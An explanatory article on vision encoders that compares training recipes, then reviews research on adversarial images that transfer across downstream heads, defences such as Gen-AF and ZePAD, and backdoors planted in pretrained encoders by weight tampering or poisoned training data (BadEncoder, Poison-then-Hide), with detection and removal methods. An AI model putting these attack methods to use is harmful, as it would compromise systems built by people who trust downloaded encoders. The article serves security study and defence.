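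K3's predecessor had already moved images to the start of training. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of image and text tokens, mixing in a small share of images throughout works better than adding many at a late stage. Brown and colleagues likewise found that delaying images until after the first quarter of training lowered the score on image questions from 42.5 to 35.0, even though the model processed the same number of images.

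Other developers have chosen differently. Brown and colleagues list Google's Gemma 4 as encoder-free and Meta's Muse Glimmer as keeping a pretrained encoder frozen. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without an encoder, but gave its successor, Inkling 2 Small, an encoder with 292 million parameters.

Joint training doesn't necessarily end reuse either. K3's encoder is already available as a separate download on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If it works well outside K3, other developers may reuse it as they would a separately pretrained encoder.

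### Where separate pretraining still pays

Brown and colleagues pretrained their encoders on the same images that they used for joint training. This isolates the effect of a separate pretraining stage, but a main reason to download an encoder is that it has learned from images the user doesn't have. The researchers acknowledge that released encoders trained on additional data might still help. Nobody has yet run the same controlled comparison with DINOv3.

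The from-scratch encoder also depended partly on earlier vision models. Qwen2.5-VL, a 32-billion-parameter multimodal model, generated the captions for joint training, and lifetime compute doesn't include the compute used to train that model. All the recipes used the same captions, so the comparison between them is fair, but a team without an existing model would need another source of good captions.

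The study measures how well language models answer questions about images. It doesn't test segmentation, depth estimation or tracking, where self-supervised encoders have their clearest advantage, and it doesn't test whether a jointly trained encoder would work for other tasks when frozen.

Its results also depend on a lot of data. Judging by the batch size and data mixture, a mid-sized run with the 1.7-billion-parameter model processes about 180 million captioned images, which gives a new encoder plenty of data from which to learn what a pretrained one has already learned. A hospital with 500 labelled scans has far less to train on. In the experiments by Gardès and colleagues, training from scratch did worse than fine-tuning even with tens of thousands of labelled microscope images. The hospital should start with a released encoder and, if it has a large archive of unlabelled scans, continue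 the self-supervised training on those. A company about to train a large multimodal model on hundreds of millions of captioned images has much less reason to pretrain an encoder first.

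## Can one altered image defeat every system built on the same encoder?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an image that causes a model to make a mistake. Attackers usually tailor it to one model. If that model is a head on a public encoder, an attacker can download the encoder and look for changes that disturb its embeddings, without knowing what the head does. Experiments since 2023 show that such changes can mislead heads for several tasks, at least on small encoders. They don't show that one altered image defeats every head, and there is reason to doubt that it would.

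### Why heads tend to fail together

A head receives only the embedding. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, and an alteration moves a picture's embedding from (0.9, 0.1) to (−0.3, 0.8). Three teams have each trained a linear yes-or-no head on this encoder. Each head answers yes if its score, a weighted sum of the two numbers, is above a threshold.

| Weights | Threshold | Score before | Score after | Answer |
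| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0.80 | −1.10 | Changes to no |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1.90 | 0.20 | Changes to no |
| (1, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.90 | Stays yes |

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about these heads. The attack fails on the third head because the two changes nearly cancel in its score. The first number falls by 1.2, which lowers the score by 1.2, but the second rises by 0.7, which raises it by 1.05.

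When an altered image changes the embedding by Δ, a linear head's score changes by w·Δ, where w is the head's weight vector. In an embedding of 1,024 numbers, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/32. A change in a random direction therefore typically has only about 3% of the effect on a given head that a change of the same size directly against w would have. To defeat many heads at once, the image must move the embedding along directions that many of them use. Heads for related tasks probably use similar directions, but this isn't guaranteed.

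An attacker can get closer to a guarantee by making the altered picture's embedding match that of some other picture. If the match is exact, every head gives the two pictures the same output. If the embeddings are a distance r apart, a linear head's scores for the two pictures differ by at most r times the length of its weight vector w. Even so, not every head will be wrong. If a photograph of a dog on a lawn gets the embedding of a horse in a field, a head that names animals will be wrong, but one that separates indoor from outdoor scenes will still be right.

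### AdvEncoder and the first tests across tasks

*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated an early attack of this kind, called AdvEncoder. The attacker has the encoder but doesn't know its pretraining images, the downstream task or the downstream images. Any change in the predicted category counts as a success.

AdvEncoder applies the same alteration to every image. One version is a faint pattern that changes each colour value by at most 10 steps out of 255. The other is a visible patch covering 3% of the picture, in the bottom right corner. Applying the faint pattern requires access to the digital file, but someone could in principle print a patch and put it in front of a camera.

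The tests covered encoders trained with fourteen methods, including SimCLR, BYOL, DINO, SwAV and VICReg. One method, SupCon, uses labels. All the main experiments used ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters, less than 4% as many as ViT-Large. The images were only 64 by 64 pixels. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates across the fourteen methods when the attacker prepared the alteration using CIFAR-10 images. STL-10 is a similar set of photographs in ten categories.

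| Downstream task | Faint pattern, CIFAR-10 encoders | Faint pattern, ImageNet encoders | Patch, ImageNet encoders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 57–94% | 70–90% | 88–92% |
| STL-10 (10 categories) | 30–72% | 45–68% | 82–92% |
| German traffic signs (43 categories) | 69–93% | 64–82% | 91–99% |
| ImageNet subset (100 categories) | 67–92% | 66–84% | 98–99% |

The range of 57% to 94% is the weakest evidence that an attack can work without knowledge of the task, because the attacker's images, the pretraining images and the downstream images all came from CIFAR-10. The traffic signs are a better test because CIFAR-10 contains none. The faint pattern still changed 64% to 82% of the answers from heads on ImageNet encoders.

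No training method was consistently safer. Averaged over eight combinations of attacker's images and downstream task, SupCon was the most vulnerable of the fourteen methods when pretrained on CIFAR-10, at 88%, and the least vulnerable when pretrained on ImageNet, at 67%. Older attacks that use one pattern for all images also worked, so the weakness evidently doesn't depend on the details of one attack. On STL-10, one of these older attacks averaged 49% across six encoders, compared with 56% for AdvEncoder, although the older attack also used a classifier trained on the pretraining data.

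The patch probably overwhelms the rest of the picture and pulls almost all embeddings to the same place, which would explain why it transfers so well between tasks. An alteration that makes a system give the same answer for every image changes 90% of the answers on a balanced test with ten categories and 99% with a hundred. The patch's success rates are close to these values, though the averages hide this.

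Some of the systems were also inaccurate on unaltered pictures. With ImageNet encoders, accuracy on these pictures was 61% to 66% on STL-10 and 38% to 57% on the ImageNet subset. An inaccurate system's answers may be easier to change, so we can't assume the attack would succeed as often against a much better encoder.

Zhou and colleagues also attacked image retrieval, which finds similar pictures by comparing embeddings and needs no trained head. On traffic signs with a DINO encoder, the faint pattern reduced retrieval precision from 88% to 31%, and the patch reduced it to 10%. They also report successful attacks on object detection and segmentation, using a larger MoCo v2 encoder that they had fine-tuned on COCO.

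None of these tests measures how often one altered image defeats several heads, because each task had its own images. With the DINO encoder pretrained on ImageNet, for example, the faint pattern's success rates on the four tasks were 83%, 62%, 68% and 76%. If four heads had been tested on the same images with these success rates, the share of images that defeated all four could have been anywhere from 0% to 62%. Testing many heads on one set of images would measure this share directly and require few resources.

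### Choosing the wrong answer in advance

A wrong answer is often of limited use to an attacker who can't choose it. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter goal. The attacker picks a target image, and the attack succeeds only if the downstream system puts the altered picture in the same category as the target. The attacker again has the encoder but doesn't know the task. Each picture is altered separately to try to give it nearly the same embedding as the target.

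The main tests used ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 with ten different methods. Animals-10, the third dataset in the table, contains photographs of ten kinds of animal. The figures are average success rates. About 10% of unaltered images would already be in the target's category.

| Images the attacker used | CIFAR-10 task | STL-10 task | Animals-10 task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 93% | 61% |
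| STL-10 | 99% | 95% | 89% |
| Animals-10 | 99% | 95% | 98% |

The attacker's choice of images mattered most on Animals-10. An attacker who used only CIFAR-10 succeeded 98% of the time against one encoder and 21% against another. Matching the downstream images helped but wasn't necessary, since images from STL-10 also gave a high average success rate.

The attack depended on altering each picture separately. When Lei and colleagues used one shared pattern for all pictures, the average success rate was 35% on CIFAR-10, 76% on STL-10 and 9% on Animals-10. A single pattern can disturb most pictures, as AdvEncoder showed, but it can't reliably make a system put them all in a chosen category. An attacker who wants to choose the category therefore has to alter each picture individually, which is easy for an uploaded file and much harder for a live camera.

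Alterations prepared on one encoder often worked on others, so an attacker may not need access to the encoder a team uses. Alterations prepared on a SimCLR encoder had an average success rate of 81% on eight other encoders, and those prepared on SwAV averaged 56%. Individual rates ranged from 4% to almost 100%. All of these encoders had the same architecture and were trained on the same small dataset, which favours the attacker. Still, these results make a private encoder a doubtful defence if its training closely follows a public recipe.

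### Larger encoders and richer outputs

Vision Transformers were vulnerable in the few tests that included them. Lei and colleagues attacked a ViT they had pretrained on CIFAR-10 with DINO's method, with an average success rate of 81% to 92%, depending on the attacker's images. Against CLIP's ViT-B/32, a Transformer trained on captions, the rate was at least 97% in eight of nine settings and 68% in the other. AdvEncoder also worked on the traffic-sign task against five versions of CLIP, the largest of which was a ViT-Large. So the weakness isn't limited to small convolutional networks or to purely self-supervised training.

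These tests leave out MAE, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which many current projects use, and vision-language models built on public encoders. The argument about shared embeddings also applies to these models. MAE's encoder learns from pictures with parts missing, but the visible parts are always unaltered, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to tolerate an adversarial patch. Experiments are needed to determine how often an attack would succeed against any of these systems.

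The difficulty of the attack may depend heavily on which of the encoder's outputs a system uses. To match another picture's class token in a ViT-Large, an attacker has to match 1,024 numbers and can adjust 150,528 colour values, which leaves a lot of freedom even if every adjustment must be small. The patch tokens together contain more numbers than the photograph, so in general no small change to a picture will give it exactly the patch tokens of a different one. This makes a segmentation head or a language model that uses all the patch tokens harder to fool by matching, though an approximate match could still mislead it. An attack that only aims to cause errors doesn't need a match.

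It is also unknown whether an alteration prepared on one DINOv3 model would work on the others. Meta distilled the smaller models from the largest one, so they may share more weaknesses than separately trained encoders do. If so, the models of different sizes now in use would be less varied than they seem.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and other simple remedies

In the tests so far, fine-tuning the encoder hasn't stopped these attacks, even though the attacker's copy no longer matches the one in use. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders on STL-10 together with their heads, and the targeted attack's average success rate was still between 84% and 100%. They think the encoders' weights hardly changed because pretraining had already brought them close to a good solution. AdvEncoder also remained effective against fully fine-tuned MoCo encoders.

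STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, and most of its categories also occur in CIFAR-10, so adapting the encoders to it required little change. Continued self-supervised training on millions of images from another field, as in the heart-ultrasound project EchoDino, would probably change an encoder much more. That might make old attacks fail, but this can't be assumed without testing.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) examined several other remedies in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, which has the same lead author as AdvEncoder. They used ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 encoders and the traffic-sign task.

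Processing pictures before they reached the encoder gave limited protection and could greatly reduce accuracy on clean pictures. Across nineteen kinds of processing, including blur, noise and compression, AdvEncoder's success rate stayed above 40% even at the strongest setting. Simulated fog and snow reduced clean accuracy by more than 50% on average at the mildest setting. Pruning, which removes some of the network's weights, had almost no effect on the attack until at least 60% of the weights were gone, and by then clean accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%. Using the downstream images to distill the encoder into a new one also lowered clean accuracy, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average.

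They also tried adversarial training, which puts altered pictures with their correct labels into the training set. Its usual form is

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where x is an image, y its label, δ an alteration no larger than ε, f the model with weights θ, and L the classification loss. The model learns to do well on the worst alteration within the limit. When only the head learned this way, attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average. This agrees with the two-number example, because the frozen encoder still moves the embedding just as far and the head can only redraw its boundary.

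### Robust fine-tuning with Gen-AF

Adversarial training of the whole network can reduce how far the embedding moves, but it can also destroy what the encoder learned in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues designed their method, Gen-AF, to limit this damage.

The first stage trains the encoder and the head on altered pictures, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the head. An extra loss keeps the distances between the embeddings of altered pictures similar to those between the embeddings of the clean originals. This resembles DINOv3's Gram anchoring, which preserves relations between patches. The second stage finds the 20% of layers that matter least for resisting alterations and trains only those on clean pictures.

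The results depended heavily on the encoder's learning rate. In first-stage tests on STL-10 with a SimCLR encoder, clean accuracy was 78% at a rate of 0.0001, 56% at 0.001 and 25% at 0.01. Accuracy on altered pictures was about one to three points lower in each case, so the higher rates failed mainly because they damaged the encoder.

The table averages the published results over ten training methods. The last column shows accuracy on pictures altered by AdvEncoder.

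| Pretraining and task | Clean, standard training | Clean, Gen-AF | Altered, Gen-AF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, then Animals-10 | 63.0 | 89.4 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 71.8 | 74.3 | 62.9 |
| ImageNet, then traffic signs | 89.1 | 99.6 | 95.3 |
| ImageNet, then 20 ImageNet categories | 71.9 | 79.2 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet, then STL-10 | 64.0 | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10 | 93.1 | 85.5 | 74.0 |

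The 26-point gain in accuracy on clean Animals-10 pictures is more likely to come from Gen-AF training the encoder on the task than from learning to resist attacks. The standard results nearly match AdvEncoder's results for linear heads on frozen encoders, so the comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the defence. The last row gives a better idea of how much clean accuracy the defence loses, because those encoders already suited the task. Accuracy there fell by 7.6 points. A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning would show the loss on the other tasks.

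Gen-AF was designed for faint alterations. For patches, Zhou and colleagues combined it with input processing, and a SimCLR system then classified more than 90% of the patched traffic signs correctly. Input processing had worked badly by itself, but the hardened encoder performed much better on the damaged pictures.

Gen-AF also reduces the savings from sharing an encoder, because it produces a separate one for each task.

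### Combining three encoders with ZePAD

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, February 2026) proposes ZePAD, a defence that aims to keep one set of encoders for many tasks. It uses three encoders. Two are public encoders from different training methods, which the developer hardens with adversarial training. The developer trains the third from scratch on clean local images. Each encoder has its own head, and the system gives more weight to the more confident heads.

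If m is the highest probability that a head assigns to any category, its weight before normalisation is

c = m · e^{3(m − 0.5)}

If one head is 90% confident and the other two are 50% confident, the first gets a value of 2.99 and the others get 0.5 each. After normalisation, the confident head has 75% of the weight. Ideally, the third encoder will be the most confident about clean pictures and the hardened ones about altered pictures. The weighting added little, however. It scored 77.7% on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 75.8% for a plain average of the three heads, and the two methods did equally well on clean pictures.

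Much of the benefit comes from using several encoders. For a DINO encoder on Animals-10, accuracy on altered pictures was 35% without a defence, 59% with three encoders and no adversarial training, and 75% with three encoders and adversarial training. An alteration prepared for one encoder often affects the others to some extent, but evidently less than it affects its target.

The next table compares defences for a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet and used on STL-10. PGD-AT and TRADES are standard forms of adversarial training. The figures without a defence come from ZePAD's baseline.

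| Defence | Clean pictures | Altered by AdvEncoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.1 | 46.2 |
| PGD-AT | 22.2 | 19.0 |
| TRADES | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Gen-AF | 68.7 | 62.3 |
| ZePAD | 82.1 | 73.3 |

A system defended with PGD-AT, a form of adversarial training, was right less often on clean pictures than the undefended system was under attack.

ZePAD's higher accuracy on clean images has a similar explanation to Gen-AF's gains. Its third encoder was trained on the downstream images, while the baseline used a frozen encoder that had not been trained on them. When pretraining and the task both used CIFAR-10, this advantage disappeared, and clean accuracy averaged 93.6% with ZePAD and 93.3% without it. In another set of tests on the same data, ZePAD lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points on average. "Zero-sacrifice" is therefore too strong, although the losses are small.

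The paper also describes its predecessor, Gen-AF, unfairly. It reports that Gen-AF reduced clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, but in Gen-AF's own tables these figures belong to two encoders with different pretraining. Gen-AF raised the second encoder's accuracy to 68.69%, from 62.81% under standard training.

A developer can harden ZePAD's encoders once and then train new heads for other tasks, which keeps part of the advantage of reuse, but the protection is weaker on tasks that weren't used for hardening. After hardening on CIFAR-10, average accuracy on altered traffic signs was 55%, compared with 75% after hardening on traffic signs and 17% without a defence. Every picture also has to pass through three encoders, which adds little computation with ResNet-18 but a lot with a backbone the size of DINOv3. A team with only a few hundred images could hardly train a good third encoder.

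Lei and colleagues also use the difference in confidence between the encoders to detect altered pictures. Average detection accuracy ranged from 64% to 83% across datasets, which is too low for most uses. If one picture in a thousand is altered, a detector that misclassifies 17% of both altered and unaltered pictures raises about 170 false alarms for each altered picture present.

### Hardening the encoder before release

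The encoder's provider could do the adversarial training instead, which would protect every downstream team without any work from them. The AdvEncoder paper tests a small version of this, using ImageNet to harden a SimCLR encoder and CIFAR-10 as the downstream task. The training slightly reduced the effect of the faint pattern, but stronger patterns still succeeded, and it had no effect on the patch.

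One small encoder and one task are too little evidence to judge the approach. The patch result is easier to generalise, because training an encoder to resist small changes across a whole picture doesn't ensure that it will resist a large change in one corner. If a provider adopted the approach, any loss of accuracy on unaltered images would also affect all its users, including those who face no attackers.

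### Attacks that take the defence into account

A defence can look strong simply because the attack wasn't designed for it. Researchers therefore also use adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to get around it. The published tests of Gen-AF and ZePAD are only partly adaptive.

The Gen-AF tests used five attacks, and in some of them the attacker also had the pretraining images. But the attacker always prepared the alterations on public encoders, not on the hardened model. The results show that attacks prepared on the public version often fail after robust fine-tuning. An attacker who obtained the hardened weights, or who could query the system many times and learn from its answers, might do much better.

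ZePAD's most demanding test gives the attacker both of its public encoders. Average accuracy on altered images ranged from 52% to 89% across six tasks, far above the undefended systems. But this attacker still lacks the third encoder and doesn't aim at the combined decision. The weighting rule is an obvious target for further testing, because one wrong head with high confidence can outweigh two correct heads with low confidence. The targeted attack that Lei and Yang published with other colleagues three months later would suit such a test, but its paper tests only ordinary fine-tuning as a defence.

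The existing tests are reasonably realistic for a company that keeps its hardened model private and limits queries. They are much less reassuring for a hardened encoder that anyone can download, because an attacker can prepare altered images using the exact weights that the downstream systems use.

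## Can a tampered encoder pass hidden behaviour to the systems built on it?

In laboratory tests, tampered encoders have passed hidden behaviour to the systems built on them. A tampered encoder can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an image includes a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The encoder works normally on other images. Even if a developer trains a head on this encoder with clean data, the resulting system can give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is in the image.

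An attack like AdvEncoder exploits weaknesses that an untampered encoder already has, so the attacker must calculate a pattern that works. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness and can choose a trigger as simple as a white square.

Researchers made most of the tampered encoders in these tests themselves, partly because few are publicly available (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023, *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*). The tests show what an attacker could do, but they don't document attacks on systems in use or measure how often such attacks happen.

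### Two routes and the access they need

An attacker can alter an encoder's weights or plant images in its training data.

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers two attackers who alter an encoder's weights. One is a provider who tampers with its own encoder before releasing it. The other downloads someone else's clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, for example on GitHub. This second attacker needs the public weights, a set of unlabelled images and at least one picture of the category the attacker wants the system to report wrongly. Neither attacker needs access to the downstream team's data or training, but the team has to use the attacker's copy. *DEFUSE* (2026), which proposes a way to detect backdoors, adds that an attacker could supply the encoder to contractors who train models for others.

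An attacker who plants images doesn't alter the encoder directly. In the scenario *DEFUSE* describes, this attacker knows only that the developer uses self-supervised training. *FIDA* (2026) adds that such attackers control only a small fraction of the training images. If the attack works, the developer trains the backdoor into its own encoder and may publish the encoder in good faith. But the attacker can't be sure the developer will collect and keep the planted images. DINOv3's developers, for example, kept only about one in ten of the Instagram images they started with.

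### How BadEncoder changes an encoder

BadEncoder modifies an encoder so that any image containing the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as a reference image, such as a photograph of a truck. The reference image and other images without the trigger keep roughly their old embeddings.

Suppose a tampered encoder produces embeddings of two numbers, near (0.9, 0.1) for trucks and (0.1, 0.9) for ships. A team trains a head that answers "truck" when the first number is larger. If a ship photograph has a white square in the corner, the encoder outputs about (0.9, 0.1), and the head answers "truck". Inspecting the head's code and training data would reveal nothing wrong, because the head applies its rule correctly and none of the training pictures contain the square.

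The table shows results for a ResNet-18 encoder that Jia and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and then tampered with. The heads were small networks trained on clean images. The last two columns show how often the system put images with the trigger in the attacker's chosen category.

| Downstream task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, tampered encoder | Chosen category, clean encoder | Chosen category, tampered encoder |
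| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German traffic signs | 81.8% | 82.3% | 2.8% | 98.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 58.5% | 69.3% | 37.5% | 99.1% |
| STL-10 | 76.1% | 76.2% | 10.4% | 99.7% |

In most of Jia and colleagues' tests, tampering changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one percentage point. The exception was house numbers, where accuracy rose by almost 11 points. They suspect that the additional training happened to improve the features for this noisy dataset. A team that compared the two encoders on house numbers would probably have preferred the tampered one.

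The attack also worked on two encoders that companies had released. Jia and colleagues call these tests "real-world case studies", but they did the tampering themselves. With trained heads, success rates were at least 98.9% on an ImageNet encoder from Google and at least 99.3% on CLIP. The rates were above 99.8% when CLIP had no trained head and chose a category by comparing images with text. One of the results without a trained head means little, because the clean version of CLIP recognised only 12% of house numbers and already gave the attacker's answer for 54% of the images with the trigger.

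One encoder can also contain several backdoors. When Jia and colleagues attacked all three tasks at once, with a different trigger for each, success rates were between 93% and 100%.

### What BadEncoder has to assume

The attacker has to guess which task and category to target, and the head must classify the reference image correctly. When three photographs of trucks were each used alone as the reference, the attack succeeded 99.7%, 11.6% and 0.2% of the time. The head had misclassified the two photographs with low success rates. Using all three together gave 99.2%, so an attacker without access to the head can compensate by using several reference images.

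Teams that use the encoder for other tasks aren't necessarily safe. Images with the trigger still have nearly the same embedding, so a head trained for a task the attacker didn't foresee would probably give them all the same answer, though not one the attacker chose.

Someone also has to get the trigger into the picture when the system is in use. In these tests, the trigger was a square covering about 10% of a small image or 5% of a larger one, big enough for a person to notice easily. Later attacks are meant to be less conspicuous. *FIDA* describes one with an imperceptible trigger that survives random changes to the image. *DSBA* (2026) describes another that generates triggers dynamically and is designed to make them hard to detect by eye or by statistical analysis.

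*DSBA* and the paper by Jia and colleagues both acknowledge that their attacks affect only users who get an encoder from an untrusted source. Planted training images don't have this limitation, because they can affect an encoder from an honest developer.

### Why the defences of 2021 failed

Jia and colleagues tried three existing defences. One of them, Neural Cleanse, examines a finished classifier. For each category, it searches for a small pattern that would make the classifier choose that category, and it raises an alarm if one category's pattern is unusually small. The tampered systems scored between 1.3 and 1.9, below the alarm threshold of 2.

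MNTD trains a second model to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. When Jia and colleagues tested it, it was right 50% of the time for complete classifiers and 52% for encoders, about as good as guessing. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 backdoored models and acknowledge that more might have helped, since its developers had used up to 2,048 of each. But Feng and colleagues note that creating one backdoored encoder by contrastive training takes 48 hours, so creating 2,048 would take one machine more than 11 years.

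PatchGuard limits how much a small region of the image can affect the answer. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 46% and 60%, but it couldn't guarantee a correct answer for any of the test images.

A more basic problem with testing the head is that the result can depend on which task the head was trained for. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with a backdoor aimed at house numbers. Neural Cleanse flagged the house-number head, with a score of 2.18, but not heads on the same encoder for STL-10 (1.23) or traffic signs (1.49). One team could therefore declare an encoder safe when it would endanger another team. A system that compares image embeddings with text has no trained head to test.

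### Planting images in the training data

According to *The Platonic Defense* (2026), Carlini and Terzis were the first to show that planted data can put a backdoor in a contrastive encoder. Their attack affects encoders trained on captioned images, such as CLIP. In Feng and colleagues' account, it makes the encoder represent images containing the trigger as similar to a chosen text, such as "a photo of truck". Saha and colleagues showed that visible patches can also put backdoors in encoders trained on unlabelled images. If a mark appears in the training data mainly with one kind of content, an encoder can learn to associate the mark with that content.

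Poisoning the training data seems less reliable than altering the weights. *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of attack on ResNet-18 encoders. Saha and colleagues' data-poisoning attack succeeded 51% of the time on average, even though the attacker had generous access to images from the target category. Its success rate ranged from 20% to 80% across six settings. BadEncoder, which alters the weights, averaged 98%. The lowest data-poisoning rates may reflect almost no effect from the attack, because Han and colleagues note that a clean system can also give the attacker's answer for 10% to 20% of images with the trigger.

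Jia, Feng, Han and their colleagues all tested contrastive encoders, so their results can't show whether masked autoencoders are more or less vulnerable to planted images. There is some reason to expect a weaker effect. A contrastive loss directly rewards an encoder for using a mark that appears in both views of an image and in few other images. A masked autoencoder's loss has no such reward, and with 75% of patches hidden, a one-patch trigger would be missing from the input in three out of four passes. But a masked autoencoder could still learn to connect the trigger with trucks if the two usually appear together, because the trigger would then help predict a hidden truck. Only a test with the same planted images could settle this. There is no obvious reason why masked autoencoders would be less vulnerable to attacks that alter the weights after training.

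### DECREE: detecting a backdoor without labels

Feng and colleagues developed DECREE to examine the encoder directly for the crowding that a backdoor causes in its embeddings. In one comparison, they measured the average cosine similarity among the embeddings of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. Adding the trigger raised the average from 0.22 to 0.29 with a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 with a backdoored one.

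A user doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE searches for one. It places the same pattern t on every image x, using a mask m that specifies how much of each pixel to replace:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

DECREE then looks for the smallest mask that raises the average similarity among the altered images' embeddings to at least 0.99. Covering most of the picture would make any encoder's embeddings similar, but a backdoored encoder should need only a small patch. DECREE reports a backdoor if the mask is smaller than 10% of the maximum size.

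The method needs the encoder's weights and some unlabelled images, which can be a small part of the pretraining data or come from a different dataset. STL-10 images, for example, were enough to distinguish clean encoders from backdoored ones pretrained on CIFAR-10. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. Neural Cleanse and a similar method took 2 to 10 minutes, after more than an hour of training a classifier.

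DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged 2 of 111 clean ones. All three misses were CLIP encoders with backdoors aimed at text. Many captions can describe the same thing, so the encoder's features for images with the trigger are less similar to one another than with other backdoors.

DECREE would probably work less well in practice than it did in these tests. For backdoors aimed at an image, Feng and colleagues included only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, and the strongest backdoors should be the easiest to find. All the encoders were convolutional ResNets, not Vision Transformers. DECREE can also miss Saha and colleagues' attack and triggers spread across the whole picture.

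In an adaptive test, the attacker knew how DECREE works and made the altered embeddings less alike. The encoder passed the scan with a score of 0.14, while the attack's success rate on STL-10 fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. Feng and colleagues consider their method robust because avoiding detection makes the attack less successful. But an attack that works 70% of the time is still serious, so passing the scan doesn't show that an encoder is safe.

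Feng and colleagues also found in 2023 that two attacks with changing triggers, adapted from supervised learning, hardly worked on self-supervised encoders. *DSBA* was designed to use changing triggers against such encoders, so their finding is no longer very reassuring.

### MIMIC: copying an encoder without its backdoor

Han and colleagues' method, MIMIC, is meant to remove any backdoor an encoder may have. It trains a new encoder, starting from random weights, to imitate the original on clean images. A backdoor stays inactive on such images, so ideally the new encoder learns only the original's normal behaviour.

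Training a student encoder simply to imitate a suspect one isn't enough to remove a backdoor. When the student learned mainly by matching the suspect encoder's final features, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time. In encoder families like DINOv3, the smaller models learned from one large network. If that network had a backdoor, they might inherit it even if their own training images were clean. The 69% comes from one setting with a small encoder, so it doesn't predict the attack's success rate in other distilled encoders, but it is a reason to test them.

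MIMIC therefore also makes the student respond to the same parts of the image as the suspect encoder, layer by layer. To decide how much each layer should count, it estimates the mutual information between the layer's output X and the encoder's final features Z:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

H(X) measures the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Z) is what remains once Z is known. Layers with more mutual information get more weight. The full loss is

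L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

where L₀ compares the final features, L₁ is a contrastive loss on clean images and L₂ compares where the layers respond. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance.

Han and colleagues prove that mutual information with the final features increases from layer to layer, and conclude that honest knowledge is mostly in the last layer. But the proof holds for any network whose layers work in sequence, clean or tampered, so it can't show where honest knowledge is. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the attack became more successful without this weighting.

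The next table shows each attack's results averaged over six combinations of pretraining dataset and downstream task. Every method had 2,000 clean images. MEDIC is an older method that also trains a fresh student. The DECREE row shows the results of trying to remove the backdoor using the trigger that DECREE found.

| Repair method | Accuracy (BadEncoder) | Attack success (BadEncoder) | Accuracy (planted images) | Attack success (planted images) |
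| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.3% | 97.7% | 72.9% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 68.2% | 17.5% | 70.4% | 16.9% |
| DECREE's trigger | 68.7% | 78.1% | 65.9% | 14.7% |
| MEDIC | 65.8% | 14.0% | 66.3% | 10.6% |
| MIMIC | 76.8% | 8.1% | 74.5% | 9.8% |

MIMIC did best of the study's eight methods on all four averages. Detecting a backdoor evidently doesn't make it easy to remove, since the BadEncoder attack still succeeded 78% of the time after a repair that used DECREE's trigger.

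Han and colleagues report no average loss of accuracy for BadEncoder, but that average depends on house numbers, where accuracy rose by about 7 points. It fell by 2 to 4 points in the other four settings. They also repaired clean encoders to measure how much accuracy users would lose if there were no backdoor. The three accuracies they give match those for repaired BadEncoder encoders to two decimal places. One set was probably copied by mistake, so it remains uncertain how much accuracy a clean encoder loses when it is repaired.

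MIMIC still reduced the attack's success when a quarter of the supposedly clean images contained the trigger. An attacker who tried to evade MIMIC succeeded only 33% of the time before the repair and 12% after. The main obstacle is scale, because the 2,000 images were 4% of the pretraining data, and 4% of DINOv3's would be about 68 million images, which few users have. A much smaller set might be enough, but training a large encoder from random weights on a few thousand images is unlikely to preserve its quality.

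### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Fine-tuning on clean images greatly weakened BadEncoder in those tests, but it is not a reliable way to clean a downloaded encoder. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a backdoor that stays dormant in the released encoder and becomes active when the user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. In tests on ResNets, CLIP and DINOv2, the attack had success rates of up to 97%.

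Earlier attacks used the same idea, but they worked only if the user froze part of the encoder or had a task close to the pretraining task. The success rate of one of them, Latent Backdoor, fell from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tuned every layer. The new attack survives full fine-tuning, even when the attacker's images come from a different dataset than the user's.

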